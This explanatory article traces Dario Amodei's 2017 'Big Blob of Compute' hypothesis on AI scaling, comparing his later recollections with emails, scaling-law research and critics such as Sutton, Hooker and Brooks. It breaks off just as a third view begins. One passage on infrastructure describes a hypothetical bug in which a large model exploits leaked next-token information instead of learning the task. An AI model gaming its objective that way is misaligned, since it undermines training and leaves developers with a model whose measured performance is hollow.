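# The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis: Dario Amodei's 2017 List of What Matters for AI Progress

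## How neural networks are trained, and what researchers disagreed about before 2018

The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis holds that a short list of ingredients, chiefly computing power, data and a training goal that keeps working at any size, determines how capable an AI system becomes, and that clever new methods matter little. Dario Amodei, a biophysicist turned AI researcher who later co-founded the company Anthropic, described it in a 2017 internal document at OpenAI, where he then worked. No published text of the document is known. Outsiders know the hypothesis from Amodei's later interviews, mainly two with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* (August 2023) and *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026).

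### Parameters, loss and objectives

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Text, sound or an image goes in as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by its parameters and adds up the results to produce a new list, and the last layer's list is the output. A model's size is its number of parameters. Before training, the parameters are random and the output is noise. Training is the search for better values.

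A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI paper with Amodei as its last author, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The loss measures how bad the predictions are. For text, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. The loss is 0 if the model always gives the correct token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it always gives that token a probability of one half, and 10.8 if it gives all 50,257 tokens equal probability.

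The loss is one example of an objective, the quantity that training is meant to improve. Networks are usually trained by gradient descent. The computer runs a batch of text through the network and calculates the loss (the forward pass). It then calculates how the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly (the backward pass). This list of slopes is the gradient. The computer moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch. In symbols, each step changes θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, η for the step size and ∇L for the gradient. Kaplan and colleagues typically took 250,000 such steps, each on a batch of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

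A network's architecture is the way its parts connect. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a running summary forward. An LSTM is a refined recurrent network. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, lets each position draw directly on all the earlier ones.

Pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL) train a model toward different objectives. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. In RL, a model acts, in a game or on a mathematics problem, and training adjusts it according to the reward its actions earn. Someone has to design that reward, which Amodei told Patel in 2023 was the main thing that slows RL down. Developers now do pretraining first and then RL. In 2017 the two were largely separate lines of work, and the famous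 RL systems learned to play games.

### What training costs and what it buys

Compute, in this field, means the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. A simple rule gives it. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. Kaplan and colleagues put the backward pass at roughly twice that, another 4N. Training on D tokens therefore costs

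C ≈ 6ND.

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰), or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 33 hours. The same amount of compute could train a model with 2 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, and the rule does not determine which option is better.

The rule leaves out some smaller computations, such as the extra work of attending to a long context, and teams count parameters differently. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reports that Kaplan's team excluded the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, while the later Chinchilla study included them. These differences hardly matter for rough estimates. For example, the open-model project Marin lists its largest Delphi model at 25 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens and 10²³ FLOP on the page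 *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026), and the rule gives 9 × 10²² FLOP.

More compute lowers the loss, and along a surprisingly regular curve. The simplest formula for that curve, a scaling law in one variable, is

L = E + A/C^γ.

L is the loss at the end of training. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove. Even a perfect model would not reach zero loss because text is partly unpredictable, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) explains. For example, "she ordered a cup of" could be followed by either "tea" or "coffee". A sets the size of the removable part, and γ sets how fast it shrinks. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the removable part by 10^−γ. Since many different models can use the same amount of compute, researchers fit the curve to the best result at each amount, a step that *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026)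 sets out formally. The formula therefore describes training in which the compute has already been divided well between model size and data.

The exponent for language is small. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without E and found γ to be about 0.05. With that exponent, ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. Their fit gives a loss of roughly 2.6 on the worked example's budget and 2.3 on ten times that budget. This means the typical probability the model assigns to the right token rises from about 7% to about 10%.

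Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, offer a reason to think that this return is better than it looks. They interpret E as the randomness in the data and the rest of the loss as the distance between the model and the real distribution. This assumes that an unlimited Transformer with unlimited data could match that distribution exactly. Some of their image models had come so close to E that the loss curve was flattening out. Yet when the team trained these models further to recognise objects, performance still improved steadily with model size. The last small reductions in loss seem to have reflected a good deal of useful learning.

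There is reason not to rely heavily on any particular exponent, though. Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate of the constant E for language, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving this constant out changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two in a test on six language models of different sizes. The law is also a fit over a finite range, with slopes that differ between experiments, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating it as a universal theorem.

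Within its range, a scaling law predicts well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, using runs with up to 10,000 times less compute. Marin registered its forecast for the 10²³ FLOP run in advance and came within 0.2%. These forecasts cover average loss. Amodei compared predicting particular abilities, such as when a model starts to do arithmetic, to predicting the weather on a particular day, which can't be done the way averages can be predicted.

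### Baidu and OpenAI, 2014 to 2017

None of these formulas for language models existed when Amodei joined Andrew Ng's group at the Chinese search company Baidu in late 2014. In *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the common opinion then was that deep learning had made progress, but the field had yet to discover the algorithms needed to match the human brain. His job was to build the best speech recogniser he could, with plenty of data and graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train neural networks). He told Patel that a postdoc has to come up with ideas that seem clever and new. He instead tried the simplest things, such as adding layers, training for longer, and using new data with fewer repeats. He treated these as independent dials, and the system improved as he turned them up. He attributes reaching a different conclusion from the field to beginner's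 luck, and says he did not measure anything precisely.

For *Deep Speech 2*, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015; listed alphabetically) trained the same network on different amounts of English speech. It got 29.2% of words wrong with 120 hours of speech, 13.8% with 1,200 hours, and 8.5% with 12,000 hours. They summarise this as a power law in which errors fall about 40% for every tenfold increase in data. Only the second tenfold increase fits that summary; the first cut errors by 53%. The smaller gain from the second would be expected if some errors are irreducible, or if the network, fixed at 68 million parameters, was getting too small for its data. Increasing the network's size from 18 million to 100 million parameters also lowered the error rate, from 10.6% to 7.8%.

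The same paper also contains evidence that architecture mattered as well as scale. The team kept the parameter count at 38 million but replaced one recurrent layer with seven thinner ones and added batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to keep training stable. The error rate fell from 13.6% to 9.5%, about as much as it had fallen when the team made the network more than five times larger. Batch normalization helped only the deeper network and made the one with a single recurrent layer slightly worse. Amodei could reply that his list includes numerical stability. Still, the team named architecture as one of three crucial components, along with data and computational scale.

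At first Amodei thought he had found a quirk of speech recognition. He says that meeting Ilya Sutskever, shortly before OpenAI started in December 2015, changed his mind. Sutskever, who became OpenAI's research leader, told him that the models "just want to learn", meaning that training generally succeeds if a network has good data, enough room and a numerically sound setup. Amodei concluded that Sutskever had seen the same pattern elsewhere, and that it was therefore general.

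Sutskever had held a similar view for years. He told David Beyer, in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, that work on an optimization method during his doctorate had convinced him that a very large, deep network trained on a lot of data will "almost necessarily succeed". In a 2015 talk excerpted in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, he called the success of simple optimization an empirical fact and said that no theorem guarantees it.

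Amodei says he tried the idea on "a lot of things" between 2014 and 2017 and kept seeing the same result. His two examples are Dota, a team strategy game for which OpenAI was training bots by RL, and robotics, which many people considered a counterexample. He answered that robot data are hard to get, but that the usual pattern held within the data available. He gives no figures for either example, and he was speaking six years later, after later results had supported the theory.

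A few emails from the time allow a partial check. OpenAI published them, partly redacted, in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), during its legal fight with Musk, a co-founder and donor. A jury later sided with OpenAI (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). OpenAI chose the emails to show that it had needed a lot of money, so they are not a neutral sample.

In February 2016 Musk wondered why researchers were taking so long to work out how machines could learn concepts. Sutskever replied that concepts were one of several unsolved problems, along with unsupervised learning, transfer from one task to another and learning over a lifetime, and that language was going "pretty badly". He thought AI was out of reach because key ideas were missing. Computers might also be too slow, he added, but nobody could tell. He considered large clusters well worth having, but less important than ideas and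 the top people who produce them. Amodei had heard a similar opinion at Baidu, and Sutskever is supposed to have talked him out of it.

By 12 June 2017, the emphasis had shifted considerably, and Sutskever now wrote in an email that 95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly. He explained that large clusters had once been useful only for running many experiments side by side, which gave so little advantage that a university laboratory could compete with Google. Recent work by many groups had made it possible to use hundreds of processors for a single experiment, a hundred times bigger than one machine could run in similar time. Sutskever also asked in the email for ten times as many GPUs within two months, so he had a motive to stress the value of hardware.

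These emails support Amodei's hypothesis on Dota but not on robotics. Sutskever reported in June that adding compute improved the Dota bots, and in July that every additional day of training made them stronger. But the June update credits the progress in robotics to a new algorithm, and the hypothesis says that clever methods seldom produce such progress. The algorithm, HER (hindsight experience replay), lets a robot learn from a failed attempt by treating wherever it ended up as the goal. Sutskever called it "non-obvious, simple, and effective" and said that it quickly solved tasks that had been unsolvable before.

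In his email of 12 July 2017, Sutskever argued both that progress depended on hardware and that important ideas were still missing. He wrote that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been right all along, but needed modern hardware to work. If computers are too slow, "no amount of cleverness" will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), just as no physicist can get far with too small a particle accelerator. Yet researchers still lacked several key ideas: how to make a system use what it knows about one thing to learn another, be curious, find underlying causes, and cope with situations unlike its training. He reconciled the two positions by arguing that finding the right ideas also depends on hardware. Judging by history, he thought researchers would find the right algorithms if they had enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in seven to ten days.

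This claim is weaker than the one Amodei reports from his own document of that year. On Sutskever's account, methods matter a great deal, and compute lets people discover them. Sutskever was too confident about the timetable, though. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, which did not happen.

Sutskever also expected the missing algorithm to emerge from agents competing in simulated worlds, and neither 2017 email, as published, mentions next-token prediction as a route to AGI. Amodei turned to text after seeing results from GPT-1, a language model that his colleague Alec Radford was building. He says he first saw them in 2017, although OpenAI didn't publish the model until June 2018. A network trained only to predict text could do quite different language tasks after a little more training, and trillions of words were still available to train it on.

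## What the 2017 document is reported to say

Amodei wrote down his conclusion in 2017 in "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" and showed it to only a few people. He told Patel in 2026 that other researchers were then working on robotics, on reasoning as a separate problem, and on game-playing by RL, and that he wrote the document to cover all of it. Language models were one line of work among many at the time, and the document was not a plan for them.

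### The two lists

The first detailed account dates from August 2023, when Amodei went through his list for Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. Patel had asked whether talk of scaling understated the role of better algorithms, since he doubted that bigger LSTMs would ever have led to a model like Claude 2. In February 2026, Patel asked what the scaling hypothesis even claimed, now that developers were also scaling up RL with no publicly known scaling law for it. The lists Amodei gave in his two answers overlap a good deal but differ.

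| Ingredient | August 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and model size | Both named, in the core group | Raw compute only (item 1) |
| Data quantity | Core group | Item 2 |
| Data quality | Core group | Item 3, which now also requires a broad range of data |
| Training length | Not named | Item 4 |
| Objective | Core group: the loss function must be rich and reward the right thing | Item 5: it must be able to "scale to the moon" |
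| Symmetries | First of three further items | Not named |
| Numerical behaviour | Conditioning, second of the three | Items 6 and 7, both about normalization or conditioning |
| Forgotten | The seventh item, "similar to things like this" | None |

In 2023 Amodei called the first group "the key four ones" and the core of the hypothesis. He had just named five things, so the count is four only if model size and compute are treated as one item. The 2026 version lists all seven items as equals, without a core group.

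Some of the differences are superficial. The 2026 list replaces model size with training length, but the rule C ≈ 6ND from the previous section ties the two together. Once a developer has fixed the compute and either the model size or the number of training tokens, the other follows. Training length was not a new idea either, since one of the changes Amodei remembers trying at Baidu was to "train for longer".

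The loss of symmetries is more serious, because symmetries was the only item about architecture. Amodei said in 2023 that a network that doesn't account for the symmetries of its data either fails or wastes a lot of compute. Convolutional networks treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image, and LSTMs do something similar across time. He added that LSTMs have a structural weakness because they cannot attend to everything that came earlier, and he placed the Transformer in this part of the list. Without the symmetries item, the Transformer could only go under normalization or conditioning, where it fits badly.

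The 2026 list makes the stronger claim because it doesn't mention architecture. In the 2023 version, some architectures are broken and somebody has to find one that isn't. Evidence that the move from LSTMs to Transformers mattered a great deal would therefore count against the 2026 list but fit fairly well with the 2023 version.

Amodei has not said why symmetries are missing from his 2026 account. He may have remembered that there were seven items better than he remembered the items themselves. In 2023 he thought the item he had forgotten was another way of setting things up so that the compute can't do its work, which sounds much more like the second numerical item of 2026 than like training length. If so, the two accounts match on six of the seven items and differ on whether the last was symmetries or training length. The 2023 account is probably more reliable here, because it is closer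 to the event and Amodei acknowledged in it what he had forgotten.

Another 2026 entry may reflect hindsight. Amodei now says the data need to be broad, while in 2023 he mentioned only their quality. Later in the 2026 interview, he explains how he saw the importance of breadth. GPT-1 was trained on a small, narrow collection of literary text, and doing better on that text did not carry over well to other tasks. Generalization began with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI did not release GPT-2 until February 2019, so if the comparison with GPT-2 taught him this, he could hardly have written it down in 2017, except as a hunch.

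The objective raises a similar but smaller problem. The examples Amodei gave in 2026, such as rewards for correct mathematics and working code, are present-day ones. But both accounts pair next-word prediction with RL, so that basic pairing is more likely to come from the document itself.

Readers of the 2023 transcript should also know that it garbles his example of conditioning. It has him saying that "atom" works better than normal "STD". He must have meant Adam and SGD. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is gradient descent in its plain form, and Adam is a popular refinement that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. (The same transcript turns "human feedback" into "immune feedback".)

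The accounts also differ in how much they rule out. In 2023 Amodei stressed that he had never meant the list to be complete, only to give a sense of the kinds of things that matter and the kinds that don't. He said that there could be nine factors or five. In 2026 he said more firmly that only a few things matter, and that cleverness, techniques and new methods don't matter very much. An eighth factor would be consistent with the 2023 version but harder to reconcile with the 2026 one. He also told Patel that his hypothesis is basically the same as "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the RL researcher Rich Sutton.

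### Who has seen it

In 2023 Amodei said he still had not made the document public. He thought he probably should, "for historical reasons", though he doubted it would tell anyone anything new. He does not seem to have published it since. In February 2026 he was again listing its contents from memory ("I think I listed seven of them"), and no published copy had appeared by early December 2026.

Amodei deliberately limited who saw the document. When Patel asked which Manhattan Project scientists he admired, he chose Leo Szilard, the physicist who realized early that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, kept the idea quiet and gave a patent to the British Admiralty. Amodei said he was reading about Szilard when he wrote the document and that the example had inspired him a bit. He added that there were other documents he showed to almost no one. He also warned that all this might just be people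 in Silicon Valley having delusions of grandeur.

凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026) is a Chinese translation of a profile by the US news outlet The Information. It describes how Amodei often wrote memos at his San Francisco apartment on a computer with no network connection, then printed them and handed them to colleagues instead of sharing a Google document. The profile does not mention the 2017 document, so it is only a guess that he produced it the same way. If he did, that would help to explain why no copy has leaked.

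Amodei's colleagues have not described the document in any detail. The closest they come is in *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the company's seven co-founders that Anthropic released, and nobody in it goes through the list. One co-founder recalls visiting Amodei's office before the two worked together and coming away thinking that AI was much more serious than expected. The co-founder says Amodei was "probably explaining the big blob of compute", along with parameter counts and the number of neurons in the brain. This is decent evidence that the phrase was in use among his friends, but the co-founder is reconstructing what Amodei said, as the "probably" shows, and is remembering a talk rather than a text.

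In November 2017, according to 凤凰网, Amodei told a Washington audience of national security specialists about systems that learn by themselves and act on their own. OpenAI had just built its Dota program, and he expected new specialised chips to speed up the company's research and help it build more powerful systems. He worried that such systems would act too fast for people to supervise, approve or even understand. He was therefore publicly linking more hardware to more capable AI that autumn, but many people could have said the same, and nothing in the report of the talk suggests that he dismissed clever methods.

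### When he wrote it

Amodei consistently dates the document to 2017. This fits his remark that Sutton's essay came "a couple years later", since Sutton published it in March 2019. His other two reference points are a year apart, which makes it harder to narrow the date further.

In 2023 Amodei could not remember whether he wrote the document just before or just after Google's Transformer paper appeared. The paper came out in June 2017, which suggests he wrote the document around the middle of that year. In 2026 he said that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote it. OpenAI did not publish GPT-1 until June 2018, so taken literally, this remark would date the document to 2018 instead of 2017.

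Amodei most likely meant internal results. He told Fridman in 2024 that he first saw results from GPT-1 in 2017, and he told Patel that Radford "was doing GPT-1" that year. Someone at OpenAI could say a model had "come out" when a colleague showed it around the office. This is an inference, and no dated record confirms it.

It also doesn't fully reconcile the two memories. GPT-1 is a Transformer, so Radford could have had results only after Google's design was available. If those results existed when Amodei wrote the document, the Transformer paper was already out, probably by some months, and it is odd that he is unsure about that. One of the two memories must be slightly off. The second half of 2017 is only a best guess. His recollection of the period is imprecise elsewhere too. In describing "those days" he mentions AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, which was first shown in January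 2019.

A difference of a few months in the document's date affects how much credit it deserves. If Amodei complained in May 2017 that LSTMs could not use information from far back in a sequence, he identified the obstacle that the Transformer was about to remove, but by November he would only have been describing what Google had already done.

### The short versions

In interviews Amodei usually lists far fewer than seven items. When Fridman suggested in November 2024 that scaling meant bigger networks, more data and more compute, Amodei agreed, then restated it as bigger networks, longer training and more data. He compared these to three ingredients in a chemical reaction. If you add more of one but not the others, the others run out and the reaction stops.

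Unlike the two long lists, the comparison describes how the ingredients relate, including what happens when one runs ahead of the rest. But it omits data quality, the objective and numerical stability. When Fridman asked what might cause a slowdown, Amodei said that the field might need a new architecture if progress slowed, and that models had seemed to level off in the past because of problems such as numerical stability, until researchers found the right fix. So he was still considering architecture in 2024, even though it is missing from the list he gave fifteen months later.

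Amodei gave an even shorter version in early 2025, in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an event at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. The hypothesis there is that more computation and more data, with "relatively simple algorithms", make AI systems better at all kinds of cognitive tasks. This version adds the simplicity of the algorithms. It also makes a much broader claim about results than the scaling laws in the previous section, which forecast only an average loss.

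In both cases Amodei was explaining scaling to a general audience, not describing the 2017 document, so it would be unfair to treat every omission as a change of mind. At CFR he dated the discovery differently, to 2019 and 2020, when he and his future co-founders were measuring the trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train.

His accounts of how sure he was also differ somewhat. He told Fridman that he "really got conviction" somewhere between 2014 and 2017. He told Patel that when he first saw the scaling in 2019, it was 50/50, though still far more likely than anyone else thought. He may have had two different questions in mind: whether bigger models keep improving, and whether the improvement reaches something like human intelligence. But the Fridman interview alone suggests he was more confident in 2017 than the 2026 interview does.

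None of this is surprising in someone recalling an old memo six to nine years later. Amodei also benefits from having believed in compute from the start, because his company has to keep raising tens of billions of dollars to buy it, as 凤凰网 notes. But he also volunteers things that don't flatter him. In the 2023 interview he says that he has been wrong about most things. In 2020, after GPT-3, he thought the models had already grasped the essence of language, and he wondered whether adding RL would be more efficient than making them even bigger. Scaling then went further than he had expected.

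It is reasonable to accept that the document existed and contained the five items that appear in both accounts: compute, data quantity, data quality, the objective and conditioning. Sutskever's emails from the same summer show that a similar view was circulating at OpenAI. The document's wording cannot be recovered, and neither can how strongly Amodei dismissed clever methods in 2017, which is what people now argue about. Neither account includes a numerical forecast, so nobody can score the document as a prediction the way they can score Marin's.

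### What the belief led to

At OpenAI, the belief led to a series of larger and larger language models. The co-founders in Anthropic's conversation remember GPT-2, the scaling laws and GPT-3 as the projects that brought them together, and one jokes that they were "the blob of people that were making things work".

The speakers give two safety reasons for scaling up the models. The first is RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. The group hoped this would let AI learn human values through language, but the models of the time "weren't smart enough" for it. One speaker calls this "the whole reason" for scaling them up. The second reason is forecasting. The safety team that Amodei had started did the scaling work because its members thought no one would take them or the safety problem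 seriously unless they could predict AI progress.

The part about RLHF holds up fairly well, even though this is a flattering story told afterwards by people who went on to found a very large AI company. In 2019, Amodei was already telling a journalist that he wanted a language model that was strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values and that people could give feedback on. "The whole reason" is still hard to accept as it stands, because RLHF does not come up when Amodei explains why GPT-1 impressed him.

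Work that began partly as a way to predict AI progress also helped speed it up. Nick Joseph of Anthropic told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, that a series of small models up to GPT-2 had shown very predictable gains from compute. This gave the team the confidence to train GPT-3, which was expensive by the standards of the day.

The belief also made Amodei's team more secretive. 凤凰网 reports that from 2018 he pushed OpenAI to review papers for information that might be dangerous to publish, and that his teams made private many of their code repositories and chat channels, which OpenAI employees normally shared. One former executive says that in 2019 the safety team feared the unfinished GPT-3 might already be AGI, and that this fear delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for months. This is one person's account, and the executive sounded rather annoyed. If the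 account is accurate, the team took the hypothesis so seriously that it overestimated GPT-3, which was nowhere near AGI.

Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020. He told CFR that OpenAI's leaders generally accepted the scaling hypothesis, and that the disagreement was over whether they took its consequences seriously enough. Someone who often spoke with the founders at the time told The Information that opposition to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, held the group together. The two explanations are compatible, and under both, the founders left for reasons other than doubts about scale.

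Anthropic applied the same thinking to a model's behaviour in Constitutional AI, one of its first big research ideas. The model reads a written set of principles and compares its own behaviour with them, which supplies a target for training. The first versions were quite complicated, but the team simplified them until they relied mostly on language models being good at multiple-choice questions. A speaker in Anthropic's conversation, evidently Amodei, says that the idea "goes back to" the big blob of compute, because an AI will learn to hit a clear target if you have data for it. After that, he says, "you just have to fiddle with enough of the details." A sceptic could fairly ask how much of the result depends on those details.

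## Three views of what decides progress

Researchers who agree that bigger models perform better still disagree about why AI improves. Amodei attributes nearly all progress to the inputs on his list. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who has worked at the research lab Cohere For AI, attributes much more of it to better methods than he does. Sutskever and Rich Sutton both helped make the case for scale but have since questioned whether developers are scaling the right thing.

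### Inputs decide, and methods clear the way

The Transformer is a problem for the view that new methods matter little. In 2023 Patel suggested that a better architecture might add no power to the compute and only remove hindrances that the older one had created. Amodei said this was roughly how he thought about it, and that "the compute wants to be free". He thought another invention as important as the Transformer was possible, but that it would speed things up "probably not by that much", because progress was already so fast.

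Amodei's main evidence is a record of failed objections. He told Fridman that critics first said models could learn syntax but not meaning, then that they could write a coherent sentence but not a coherent paragraph, and more recently that they couldn't reason or would run out of data. Each time, he says, either researchers found a way around the problem or scaling was the way around it. He admits that this is only inductive inference. This record is also imperfect evidence for his hypothesis, since a way around a problem may well be a clever method rather than more scale.

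Amodei also has an explanation of why size should help, which he calls "pure speculation". Language has a few very common patterns and a long tail of rarer ones. Some words appear constantly, nouns and verbs have to agree, and beyond that come the structure of sentences and the themes of paragraphs. A tiny network learns that a sentence needs a verb but is terrible at choosing one. A slightly bigger one writes good sentences and bad paragraphs. He compares this to the electrical noise in a resistor, which falls off smoothly as one over the frequency. (He calls it thermal noise, which is actually about equally strong at all ordinary frequencies. The kind he describes is flicker noise.)

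Suppose, for example, that a language has a million patterns, and the nth most common one appears with frequency proportional to 1/n. The ten most common patterns make up 20% of all occurrences, the hundred most common 36%, and the thousand most common 52%. Each further tenfold increase in the number of patterns learned adds 16 percentage points. If the frequencies fall slightly faster, as 1/n^(1+α), and there are infinitely many patterns, the share of occurrences still unlearned after a model learns the n most common patterns shrinks roughly as 1/n^α. If the number of patterns a model learns also grows in proportion to its compute, this share has the same form as the removable part of the loss, A/C^γ, with γ = α.

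Amodei gives no reason to believe that last condition. He told Patel he could see why each order of magnitude should capture more of the distribution, but not why the improvement is so smooth. His colleague Jared Kaplan had tried to explain it through the geometry of the data, but Amodei still thought nobody really knew. The long tail makes scaling seem reasonable after the fact, but it did not let anyone predict the exponent.

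In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) draws on 70 years of AI research to show that search and learning beat methods built on human knowledge in several fields. Amodei calls the short essay's hypothesis basically the same as his own. Chess researchers tried to program human understanding of the game, but a massive search on special hardware beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. About 20 years later, search and self-play succeeded in Go. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers replaced their hand-designed edge detectors with networks that learn.

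Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, but the drop takes slightly longer than a typical research project. Within one project, building in what people know about the problem always helps. Over a longer period, the gains level off and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way, while search and learning keep improving as computation grows.

This is close to Amodei's view, but "basically the same" overstates the similarity. Sutton objects to building human knowledge into a system, but he doesn't say that methods are unimportant, and his essay favors two of them, search and learning. Search is on neither of Amodei's lists. They also disagree about symmetries, which Amodei included in 2023 and which Sutton names among the things designers should not build in. Sutton is not entirely consistent here, because he also praises modern vision networks that use convolution,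 which builds in a symmetry. Amodei's 2026 list leaves out symmetries, which brings it closer to Sutton's essay. Sutton's more famous text may have partly shaped how Amodei remembers his own document, but this is only a guess.

The strongest version of Amodei's view also explains why the field took so long to discover scaling. Making a network bigger is easy, but it helps only if several other conditions hold. The model must not be able to meet the objective through a shortcut. The data must contain many patterns that are hard but learnable. The architecture must be able to express those patterns and remain numerically stable as it grows, and the optimizer must keep making progress. If any of these conditions fails, the bigger model is no better, and a researcher reasonably concludes that scaling does not help.

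A fifth condition, missing from both of Amodei's lists, is infrastructure, meaning the software and engineering needed to train one model on many machines without subtle bugs. Some bugs get worse with scale. For example, a programming error might leak a little information about the next token to the model meant to predict it. A small model may be unable to use the leak, while a large one learns to exploit it and becomes useless. Avoiding such errors takes great skill, though it wouldn't be considered a new idea.

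### Better methods do much of the work

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues against laws that single out AI models by how much compute was used to train them. She also challenges Sutton directly. She grants that increasing model size has reliably produced gains and calls it the "most de-risked tool" available. But she thinks it is popular partly for managerial reasons, because a bigger model fits into a company's quarterly planning and is safer to propose than a new optimization technique. If she is right, the success of scaling partly reflects what companies chose to pay for.

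As evidence, she notes that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

These examples are weaker evidence against Amodei's view than they seem, because they compare model sizes and his list is about compute. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 22.5 times as many tokens uses as much compute as one with 180 billion parameters. The smaller models may also have had better data, which is on his list. Leaderboard scores can also rise when developers choose training data that resemble the tests. The examples refute the claim that the bigger model always performs better, but Amodei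 does not make that claim.

Hooker's case is stronger when she describes where the gains came from. Some of her sources of progress are already on Amodei's list, such as removing duplicates and other poor data. Preference training, such as RLHF, arguably belongs under the objective. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so it depends on compute used earlier. But chain-of-thought reasoning (having a model work through intermediate steps), looking up documents, using tools and reading longer inputs add little or no training compute, and Amodei's list has no item for them. Several of them do use more compute when the model runs, and Hooker points out that a count of training operations misses this.

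She concludes that better optimization and architectures set "the rate of return for a given unit of compute". She adds that an architecture limits how much scaling can achieve, and she expects the next big gain in efficiency to need an entirely different architecture.

Hooker and Amodei both start from the fact that networks learn common patterns early, because training minimizes the average error, in which rare cases hardly count. Making a model much larger therefore helps mostly with rare cases. Amodei takes this as a reason for confidence, since there is always more to learn, while Hooker considers scaling an inefficient way to learn a very small part of the data. The calculation above is consistent with both views. In the last tenfold increase, the model has to learn 900,000 patterns to gain 16 percentage points, the same gain that came from learning 90 patterns in an earlier step. Hooker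 and Amodei disagree about whether a better method could learn the rare patterns far more efficiently.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to Sutton's essay within a week of its publication. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), he argues that learning systems still need human ingenuity, but in a different place. Convolutional networks work well on images because people built the right symmetry into them. He says training would take many orders of magnitude more computation if a network had to learn this symmetry itself. Someone also has to choose the architecture, plan the training and assemble the data. Brooks calls leaving out this work "sleight of hand".

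Brooks's example is a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this error, because they know that stop signs are red. The network had no built-in way to work out an object's real colour from the pixels, and tens of millions of images were too few to teach it. Brooks says that if the answer is to build a better training set, people are still putting their knowledge in through the data.

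This is a good reply to the claim that scale removes the need for human thought. It works less well against Amodei, who lists data quality as an ingredient, although choosing good data surely takes some cleverness. Brooks was also too pessimistic about hardware. He thought slower chip improvements and rising power use would make Sutton's approach impractical. Costs rose enormously, but companies paid them. Amodei told Fridman in 2024 that leading developers were working at a scale of roughly $1 billion, and he expected them to aim for $100 billion clusters by 2027.

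The second view also holds that compute alone is a poor guide to what a model can do. Hooker's follow-up, *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), argues that scaling laws reliably predict only the loss in pretraining, and that many abilities improve irregularly. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, an investor's commentary on the paper, quotes her describing results on practical tasks as "murky or inconsistent". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more favourable to scaling, and describes predictable gains on tasks as varied as image recognition and writing code, across a millionfold range of model sizes. But it agrees that these laws predict technical measures rather than how useful a model will be. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied.

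GPT-5 then used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch, reported by the news site Transformer. Some people took this as a sign that scaling was over. Transformer gives two more ordinary explanations, that data centers take time to build and that researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. The second explanation supports Hooker's view, and it fits Amodei's list only if "compute" covers much more than pretraining.

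### The recipe lacks a component

The third view is that current models lack something that more of the same inputs will not supply, and that reaching something like human intelligence will take one or a few discoveries. Hooker's main argument is instead about many improvements that add up.

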